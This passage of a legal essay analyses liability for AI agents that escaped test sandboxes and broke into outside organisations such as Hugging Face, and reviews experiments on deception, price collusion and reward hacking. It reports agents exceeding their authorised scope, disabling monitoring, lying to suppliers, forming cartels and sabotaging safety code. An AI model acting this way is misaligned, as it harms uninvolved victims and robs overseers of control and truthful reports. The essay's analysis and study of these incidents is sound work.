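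Many of those agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so anyone who knew about the faulty tasks had some reason to expect cheating, though expecting a break-in at another company would have taken much more foresight.

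OpenAI's staff noticed trouble well before July, according to its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
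| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in and stops the tests |

The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which confirmed that they matched the ones taken in the attack. If this chronology is right, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening.

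### What Anthropic told Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, in three incidents that each affected a different organisation. Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

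Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the text. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Claude therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise.

The three models involved behaved differently as evidence grew that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation and went ahead. A research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses for public products but kept the models' safety training, so it had not reduced refusals the way OpenAI had.

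The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic found the first signs on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and contacted the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. Meta and Google have since disclosed similar incidents, according to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

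The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Authorisation has to come from whoever controls the computer, so no prompt from OpenAI could have authorised its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Intent is the harder element to prove. A court can attribute an employee's intent to her company, but in the published accounts no employee chose Hugging Face as a target or knew that agents were inside its systems. The agents chose the target, and prosecutors cannot charge a program. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with experience of hacking cases, says an agent does not count as a person or resemble an employee for this purpose, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article.

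If an engineer had typed "get into Hugging Face and bring back the answers", her use of an agent would not protect her, because federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if she had done it herself. She would probably also be responsible if she had typed "break into whichever company has the answers", because she would have intended the unauthorised access even though she let the agent choose the victim. According to OpenAI and Anthropic, the test instructions asked only for attacks on practice targets.

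In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to show how weak computer security was. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the United States. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Act, holding that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris did not pick each computer his program entered, but he had designed it to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI, by contrast, had built a sandbox to keep its agents out of other organisations' computers.

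Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to recklessly cause damage, but only when the access was intentional and unauthorised, so recklessness in sandboxing an agent would not be enough. Prosecutors would need another statute, or evidence that somebody learned of the access and let it continue.

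Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to hack anyone. On the published facts, he is right. But if a message showed that an engineer saw on 11 July that agents were inside Hugging Face and let them finish, a prosecutor could argue that she intended the access from then on. The majority in *Quoine* similarly took into account what the programmer learned while his software was running.

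The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September, when Tucker's report appeared. Its director, Kash Patel, had suggested at a congressional hearing that it would pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic unless new evidence emerges. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law.

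### The owner of an unlocked tiger's cage

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and fails to lock its cage. The owner did not intend what the tiger did but "knew it could have", and so is responsible. Nelson wasn't sure the comparison fitted the models, but thought it was a decent framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain their agents in different ways. OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could break through defences, so it had reason to doubt that any single barrier would hold. It also had more warnings than Anthropic did. Anthropic's agents had open internet access, which nobody had checked for. This mistake was more basic, since Anthropic and Irregular could have tested the connection before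 starting, and the incidents then went unnoticed for up to three months.

Taken literally, the comparison would lead to a stricter rule than the one Nelson described. In American tort law, the owner of a wild animal is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if she locked the cage and checked it every night. Under that rule, liability for harm caused by an AI agent would not depend on how well the agent was sandboxed. Nelson's argument depends on what the owner knew and failed to do, which is closer to recklessness or negligence.

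Ghappour also prefers to treat these cases as negligence. He would ask whether the companies had done enough to keep the agents off the internet, restrict their targets and monitor them. He thinks the companies are more at fault because both had strict safeguards against hacking and deliberately switched them off. This argument has some force, but turning off a safeguard for a test is careless only if nothing adequate replaces it.

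Ghappour would bring his civil case partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act lets victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design, so state negligence law may be a better basis. A victim would still have to prove that the negligence caused it a loss. Hugging Face may never sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he doesn't want to sue OpenAI, although he wants the law to hold companies responsible when they are at fault.

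### The lawsuits and the European investigations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit is in San Francisco Superior Court and names OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to do so. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced harmful code.

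LASST is asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", and there was no reported ruling by 5 December. LASST may first have to show that it is entitled to sue, because section 502 gives that right to the computer's owner or lessee.

The California wording suits these facts better than the federal Act's because knowledge is enough and "causes to be accessed" describes a company whose agents accessed the systems. But LASST still has to prove what OpenAI knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI's chronology supports part of this, since its staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal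 OpenAI service. That doesn't show they knew agents were entering Hugging Face.

The events of late May could help LASST more. On 26 May, in unrelated work, agents used strangers' leaked credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about that time, but it doesn't say whether the team saw what the agents were doing on Hugging Face. If it did, somebody at OpenAI knew six weeks before the break-in that agents would use other people's accounts there.

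LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Barring that defence does not prove that OpenAI knew anything.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). LASST needs to show that OpenAI knew about unauthorised access, whereas Bonta alleges that it knew its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI admits that it switched some of them off, so the dispute will probably be about whether it knew the remaining ones were too weak.

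*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is an allegation of negligence, not of knowledge. Bonta wants a court order, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is a poor answer on knowledge because it implies that OpenAI knew about the problem too.

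*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 30 September that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning shows that Anthropic had considered that it might have to pay for harm caused by its agents, though the warning is not an admission of fault.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model for violating it through negligence, so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. But some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

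The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they had planned isolated tests and that an accident cannot turn an isolated test into a real-world one. The Commission could reply that the agents were operating in real-world conditions once they reached the internet, whatever the companies had planned.

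### Whether a testing purpose is an excuse

Both companies wanted to know how well their models could hack, partly to design safeguards before release. This is a good reason to write instructions that would look sinister in another setting. Zheng's team in Yuyao also removed a model's restrictions to get forbidden behaviour from it, but they were selling the result. When agents left the sandbox and broke into other systems, they spoiled OpenAI's test, because an agent that steals or fakes an answer doesn't show whether it can do the task. This is strong evidence that nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-ins.

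A good purpose is a weaker defence against an accusation of recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code the risk must be unjustifiable, so a court could weigh the benefits of testing, but those benefits justify only the risks that the test requires. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had to relax their refusals, but closer monitoring would not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts in June and early July, but it did not detect the escape of 8 July until after the break-in. It says that the system it has since introduced, which also checks the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Similarly, a laboratory may have a good reason to grow a dangerous virus when developing a vaccine, but it must keep the room sealed because that work involves a dangerous virus.

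The security industry usually deals with this problem through consent. A firm may attack a bank's network if the bank has hired it to look for weaknesses, but its professional purpose is no defence if it deliberately attacks another bank. Morris also wanted to expose weak security, and the court convicted him. OpenAI and Anthropic could consent to attacks on their own practice machines, but not on systems belonging to Hugging Face or the other victims.

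The moral position is similar. Someone who runs a dangerous test for the public's benefit deserves less blame than someone who runs it for amusement. But the organisations the agents broke into had not agreed to the risk, and some of the benefit went to companies that were developing products to sell.

### Whether silence about limits is permission

In the Digital Journal article *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, Kervin (2026) offers another reading of OpenAI's case, that "nobody told them not to". A missing rule is usually poor evidence that a prompt's author meant to allow something. A manager who tells an assistant to get a document by Friday does not forbid burglary, because she assumes he will not consider it. Silence is also weaker evidence than "Nothing is off limits", because whoever wrote that had at least thought about limits and decided against them.

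Anthropic's prompt set a boundary of a kind by stating that Claude had no internet access. The statement described the environment and didn't forbid anything, but it shows what the author believed. Someone who wanted Claude to attack real companies would have had no obvious reason to say it couldn't reach them, so the statement is good evidence that the author didn't intend the harm. It also shows how little care went into checking whether it was true. The statement probably helped cause the harm, because Claude relied on it when it treated real systems as simulated.

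Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope, but it does not report having tested this. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. When OpenAI replaced its generic research prompts with the Codex prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model in that product, the rate fell by more than 99%. This result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the prompt's wording.

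The result still makes OpenAI's silence harder to excuse than the manager's. Someone at the company had already thought of the danger, since there were written instructions telling Codex to stay within bounds, but the test ran without those instructions. OpenAI could explain that cautious instructions might make a model hold back and hide its full ability. That is a sensible reason to leave out a general request for caution, but a much less convincing one for leaving out "attack only the machine assigned to you", which would not stop a capable model from completing the task honestly.

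The agents' reasoning is a further argument against treating a prompt's silence as permission. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical but joined in because they thought it would help the group. This finding does not depend on a few odd examples, since the researchers had access to more than a thousand transcripts. If the agents recognised a limit that the prompt did not mention, they did not break in simply because they misunderstood the prompt. OpenAI's experiment suggests that one more sentence in the prompt might still have made them more likely to respect the limit, but the company's training was also at fault. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to use.

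### A second break-in after the first

Suppose another developer ran the same kind of test in September 2026, with relaxed refusals, a generic prompt and a similar sandbox, and its agents broke into a hospital's network. The prompt would be much stronger evidence of the developer's state of mind than the same words were in early July, because by September the whole industry had read about OpenAI's incident. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. xAI had notice of what Grok was doing from complaints, while this developer would have notice of the risk from another company's accident. If it knew about the accident and changed nothing, it would have consciously disregarded that risk.

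She still would not have acted with purpose, and a federal hacking charge might fail. A Senate report on the 1986 Act explained that Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to focus on people with a clear intent to enter someone else's computer. A developer who restarts a dangerous test does not clearly fit that description, even if she is nearly certain that some agent will get out. California's "knowingly" standard might cover her, though she could say she did not know which computers the agents would enter.

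OpenAI may have had its own first incident before the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint lists earlier cases involving other organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation. If staff knew of several of these incidents before 8 July, the company was knowingly running a risk that had already materialised. If they discovered most of them in the review after the break-in, the number of incidents is better evidence of poor monitoring, and so of negligence.

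Before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, its staff had closed the route that the agents used in the previous incident, removed a shared credential and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. This suggests that they thought they had fixed the problem, which is evidence against recklessness. But they had also learned that the agents would attack whatever stood between them and a solution, and closing one route did not change that. A more cautious team would have kept the tests off until it had checked the other routes.

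OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although another team had seen some of the messages in May. If a court combined what the different teams knew, as in *Bank of New England*, it would probably find that the company knew its agents had escaped before, but not that the company intended to attack Hugging Face.

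Later tests will be harder to defend. Boone notes that early in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, so the company can no longer assume that monitoring alone will catch an escape. Anthropic has written that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and OpenAI has measured a large drop in attacks under a more careful setup. If either company left a clear statement of scope out of its next hacking test without a good reason, and agents broke out again, the omission would be good evidence of recklessness.

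## Experiments on vague and permissive instructions

A court usually sees one prompt and has to guess how the model would have behaved under different wording. Researchers can vary the wording, or give the same wording to several models, and count how often each behavior occurs. They have also studied the people who give instructions, including whether they ask a machine to act dishonestly when they would not do so themselves, and whether delegating protects them from blame.

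### Cheating through rules, examples and goals

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without spelling out how. Three of its four main studies used a standard test of honesty, in which participants see a die roll on a screen and report the number, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

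In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
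| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did gave nearly the same results.

Turning a dial towards profit lets people cheat through a program without stating the lie, which they have to do when they write a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people can go on seeing themselves as honest. Even writing rules seems to have been easier than lying in person, since honesty fell by 20 percentage points when people wrote them, a drop the researchers had not expected.

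The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of vagueness. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls. That doesn't fully rule out confusion, because participants who picked a middle setting out of uncertainty would also have got inflated reports. But people who rolled and reported for themselves hardly cheated, so confusion is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

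### Written requests to cheat

Developers write system prompts in ordinary language, so the third study is closer to their situation. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for a human assistant and for a language model. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, which is roughly the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. The participants asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human. Ordinary language allows people to be vague, but most of these participants asked for honest reports, so the dial's results should not be applied to system prompts in general.

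Some participants hinted at what they wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the model to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The participant didn't tell the model to cheat, but most readers would understand what they were hoping for.

Readers and writers often disagreed about what an instruction meant. Independent raters thought 40% of the instructions asked for dishonesty, while the writers admitted to 25%. The writers had a reason to understate their intentions, and the raters may have read dishonesty into clumsy sentences. A juror who reads "Nothing is off limits" faces the same difficulty, but without knowing what the writer stood to gain, which in the experiment was only 25 cents.

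Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to 975 people and to language models. Nearly all of them complied with requests for honesty. When an instruction's author wanted the highest possible score regardless of the die rolls, the models complied about 95% of the time and the people about 40%, even though the people earned more by complying. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, where the tax went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing and the people with about 25%.

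This difference matters for foreseeability. A manager who asks an employee to falsify a report knows that the employee may refuse. An app developer who has seen a model comply with the same request 95 times in 100 can be practically certain of the result over a few dozen requests. But she needs figures for the model she is using, and newer models have since replaced the ones used in the experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

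The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" did little to stop the three newer models from cheating on the die rolls. Only a flat ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, made most of their reports honest. The same ban was less effective in the system prompt. An app developer who adds a line about integrity may sincerely want good behaviour, but unless she tests the line, she has little reason to assume it works.

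### Blame for a delegated choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found, in an experiment without machines, that delegating a harmful choice can considerably reduce the blame for it. Groups of four students divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40, either fairly, with five points for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the other two. The first player could choose the division or leave the choice to the second, who also gained from the unfair one. Afterwards, one of the other two could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

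First players who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. Many first players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers did not become harsher towards people who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

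In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die that everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. First players lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair division, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. A die cannot share the blame, so the punishers were presumably more lenient because the first player had only risked the unfair result. Criminal law similarly treats recklessness as less serious than purpose. Delegating to a person reduced the punishment much more, probably because there was somebody else to punish.

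A language model is like the second player in that it composes its own response, and like the die in that it has nothing to lose. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) bears on which comparison onlookers find more natural. In its experiment, participants could delegate a logic task that determined another person's pay, some to a human and others to a program. The researchers had set the program to be exactly as accurate as the humans. People who delegated to the program escaped punishment more easily. The harm came from wrong answers rather than greed, so the result is more relevant to careless delegation than to deliberate wrongdoing.

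People also delegate slightly more when others can't see them do it. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an experiment on economic games, participants left 42% of decisions to an AI model when this was hidden from the other players and 38% when it was visible. They may have wanted to avoid blame, or they may have expected the other players to treat them worse if they knew.

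Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that predicted punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. It divides responsibility according to how much each person's choice raised the probability of the bad result. Suppose a quarrel has a 1% chance of ending in a written threat when people have only ordinary writing tools, and an app developer's prompt, "Nothing is off limits", raises this to 5%. A user then decides to request a threat and post it, which raises the probability to 100%. The developer accounts for 4 of the 99 percentage points of increase, so the measure assigns about 4% of the responsibility to the developer and 96% to the user.

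The calculation is a poor guide to what the developer deserves, though it may describe how onlookers react. It gives her 4% whether she was helping novelists or hoping to sell threats. It also covers only one quarrel at a time, but her prompt affects every customer's quarrels.

### Two prompts for a pricing agent

A small change in wording can have effects that its author did not intend. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents running on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent could see the other's past prices but could not send messages. All of them had instructions to make long-run profit their top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The rest of the wording differed:

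- The first prompt told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The second allowed "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Neither prompt suggested cooperating with the competitor. On the researchers' price scale, ordinary competition would produce a price of 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Agents with the second prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between those prices. Agents with the first prompt charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to the maximum possible.

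The difference in wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. The second prompt gave them no new information, since agents with the first prompt consistently agreed, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more. But agents with the first prompt wrote more often in their plans about avoiding price wars. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's profit margin. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount.

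A shopkeeper could easily write the first prompt in good faith. Telling an assistant not to harm profits is ordinary business advice, and she may not know that a competitor is using a similar agent. If she asked ChatGPT whether the prompt would lead her to collude, it might reassure her, as it did when the researchers asked. She would want profit but would not intend to collude. Under US antitrust law, high prices are generally not illegal unless the sellers have agreed on them.

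Experts would also struggle to predict how a sentence in a prompt will affect an agent's behavior. Economic theory suggests that sellers who care less about the future should compete harder, so the researchers told the agents that earlier profit was better than later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as under the second prompt, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

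Fish and colleagues studied a simple market with two sellers, so the exact prices mean little for a real shop. But the tendency persisted when they repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, with an average price of 1.79. Companies also have more warning than they did in 2024. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has told them that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A large retailer that knows of this research and never checks its agents' prices would have a weaker claim to good faith than the shopkeeper.

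### One instruction given to several models

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has given different models the same permissive instruction. In its simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock and prices and deals with late deliveries and hostile suppliers. Andon Labs tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. The instruction sets a goal and seems to lift limits on how to reach it, but it doesn't tell the model to lie. In a version called Arena, several models compete at the same location.

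At the end of July 2026, Andon Labs published an Arena round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own to $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026).

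Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. It started a wholesale business without instruction and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers and ignored refunds. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, a record for the simulation.

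Models also behaved very differently in earlier rounds. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, Futurism reported. In April, GPT-5.5 used "clean tactics" and beat Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

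Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next Claude model, Opus 4.8, had largely stopped negotiating deceptively and seeking power, but that both behaviors returned with Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor was "quoting lower", and it was the only one of three models in its Arena round to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to collude.

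An app developer could not have learned all this from the model developer's safety reports. Days before the July results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be accurate, because Anthropic measured deception in its own standard audits, not under Andon Labs' instruction.

A model that recognises a simulation might also lie more freely because no real person would be harmed. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replied that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell simulations from real business. Anthropic's hacking tests support his caution, since Claude attacked real companies after concluding that they were part of an exercise.

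### Whether the model or the prompt's author is at fault

Fish and colleagues found that changing the prompt given to the same model changed prices. When Andon Labs gave different models the same instruction, some lied more than others. It is therefore a mistake to blame misconduct entirely on the prompt or the model without testing both.

Sometimes there is no sensible way to divide the effect between them. Suppose a real vending company could choose between two models and two instructions, and that tests found these invented rates of lying per 100 negotiations:

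| | "Make money honestly" | "Do whatever it takes to make money" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 40 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 |

If the company used model A with the second instruction, changing the instruction would have prevented 38 of the 40 lies, and changing the model would have prevented 37. These figures add up to more than 40 because most of the lies required both the permissive instruction and a model inclined to treat it as permission to lie. The company and the model developer could each have prevented nearly all the harm, so neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

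Andon Labs' comparison corresponds only to the right-hand column. Every model received the same instruction, so the results can't show how much of Opus 5's lying was due to "whatever it takes". Opus 5 might still have invented supplier bids if it had simply been told to run a profitable business. The dispute over causation in the Alien Chat case concerned a similar gap in the evidence.

The model's conduct is also weak evidence of what the prompt's author wanted. Managers often tell employees to do whatever it takes, and they usually mean that employees should work hard and trust them to understand that fraud is not included. An owner who gives a model the same instruction may expect the same understanding, and with GPT-5.5 she might have been right. If Opus 5 invents a bid, the broad wording of her instruction does not show that she intended the lie.

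Her position changes if she finds invented bids in her records and keeps both the model and the instruction, because she then knows how this model responds to that instruction. Published tests give weaker notice. A company that builds purchasing agents should know about Andon Labs' results, but the owner of three vending machines may never have heard of them.

### Permission to cheat during training

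A developer may also write a permissive instruction to prevent harm. During training, a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the visible test but fails on everything else. Engineers call this reward hacking. They would prefer to remove every loophole, but some always remain, and a model that learns to exploit them may start to misbehave in other ways.

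MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in 2025 with real coding exercises that the company used for training. After the model learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious requests. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in the system prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

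The line probably changed what the model learned from being rewarded. A model rewarded for cheating when the rules forbid it learns that it is the sort of model that breaks rules, and it applies this elsewhere. If the instructions allow cheating, the model is following them when it cheats, so the training does less to encourage cheating, or anything worse, once the permission is gone.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) went further and ordered the misconduct. They trained small models on faulty examples while instructing them to produce that fault, then tested them without the instruction. One group of examples consisted entirely of code written to pass a single test. Models trained on it with an order to cheat later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than models trained on it without the order. With two of the four orders the researchers tried,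 the model did better than it had before training.

The method also reduced flattery and abusive language, and stopped a model from relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse. In four of five comparisons, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it after it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

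The method can fail or backfire. In the flattery experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the bad behaviour could remain hidden until a prompt resembled the one used in training, and that even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger it. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the models trained on their own responses or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

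Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect even when the system prompt gave no permission to misbehave. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The resulting model gave malicious or dangerous answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code. An app developer could write that instruction with no thought of harm and no way to foresee the result. The model developer would be better able to foresee it, since it would know, or could find out, what the model was trained on.

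A prosecutor who found an unexplained instruction to cheat in a company's files would need to know more before she could fairly treat it as proof of bad intent. She would need to know whether the company used it in training or in a finished product, and whether engineers removed it before release and tested the model afterwards. Anthropic's explanation would not help an app developer who left the same instruction in a prompt that customers were using, because at that stage the model is following the instruction rather than learning from it.

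### From group averages to one author

Experiments can show that a danger exists more easily than they can prove what one person intended. Most participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiment moved the dial away from accuracy, but that doesn't mean a particular app developer with a vague prompt is probably dishonest. The participants were anonymous and had a few cents at stake. A developer may have far more to gain from misconduct, but she also has a reputation to protect, lawyers to consult and records that others may later read. Companies tend to write prompts in teams, and a vague sentence may be all that several people could agree on.

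Bartling and Fischbacher measured punishments by students in Zurich reacting to a game. Jurors hear evidence about a real victim and deliberate together, so they may be less willing to excuse someone who delegated. The experiment still gives a defendant's lawyer a reason to stress how independently the model acted, and a prosecutor should expect that argument to be more persuasive than it deserves.

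Published research can help a court establish what a competent developer could have known when she wrote the prompt, but it cannot replace a test of the actual model and prompt. If she wrote the prompt in May 2026, a result published that August cannot show that she was careless in writing it, though it may give her a reason to go back and check it.

### Vagueness chosen for deniability

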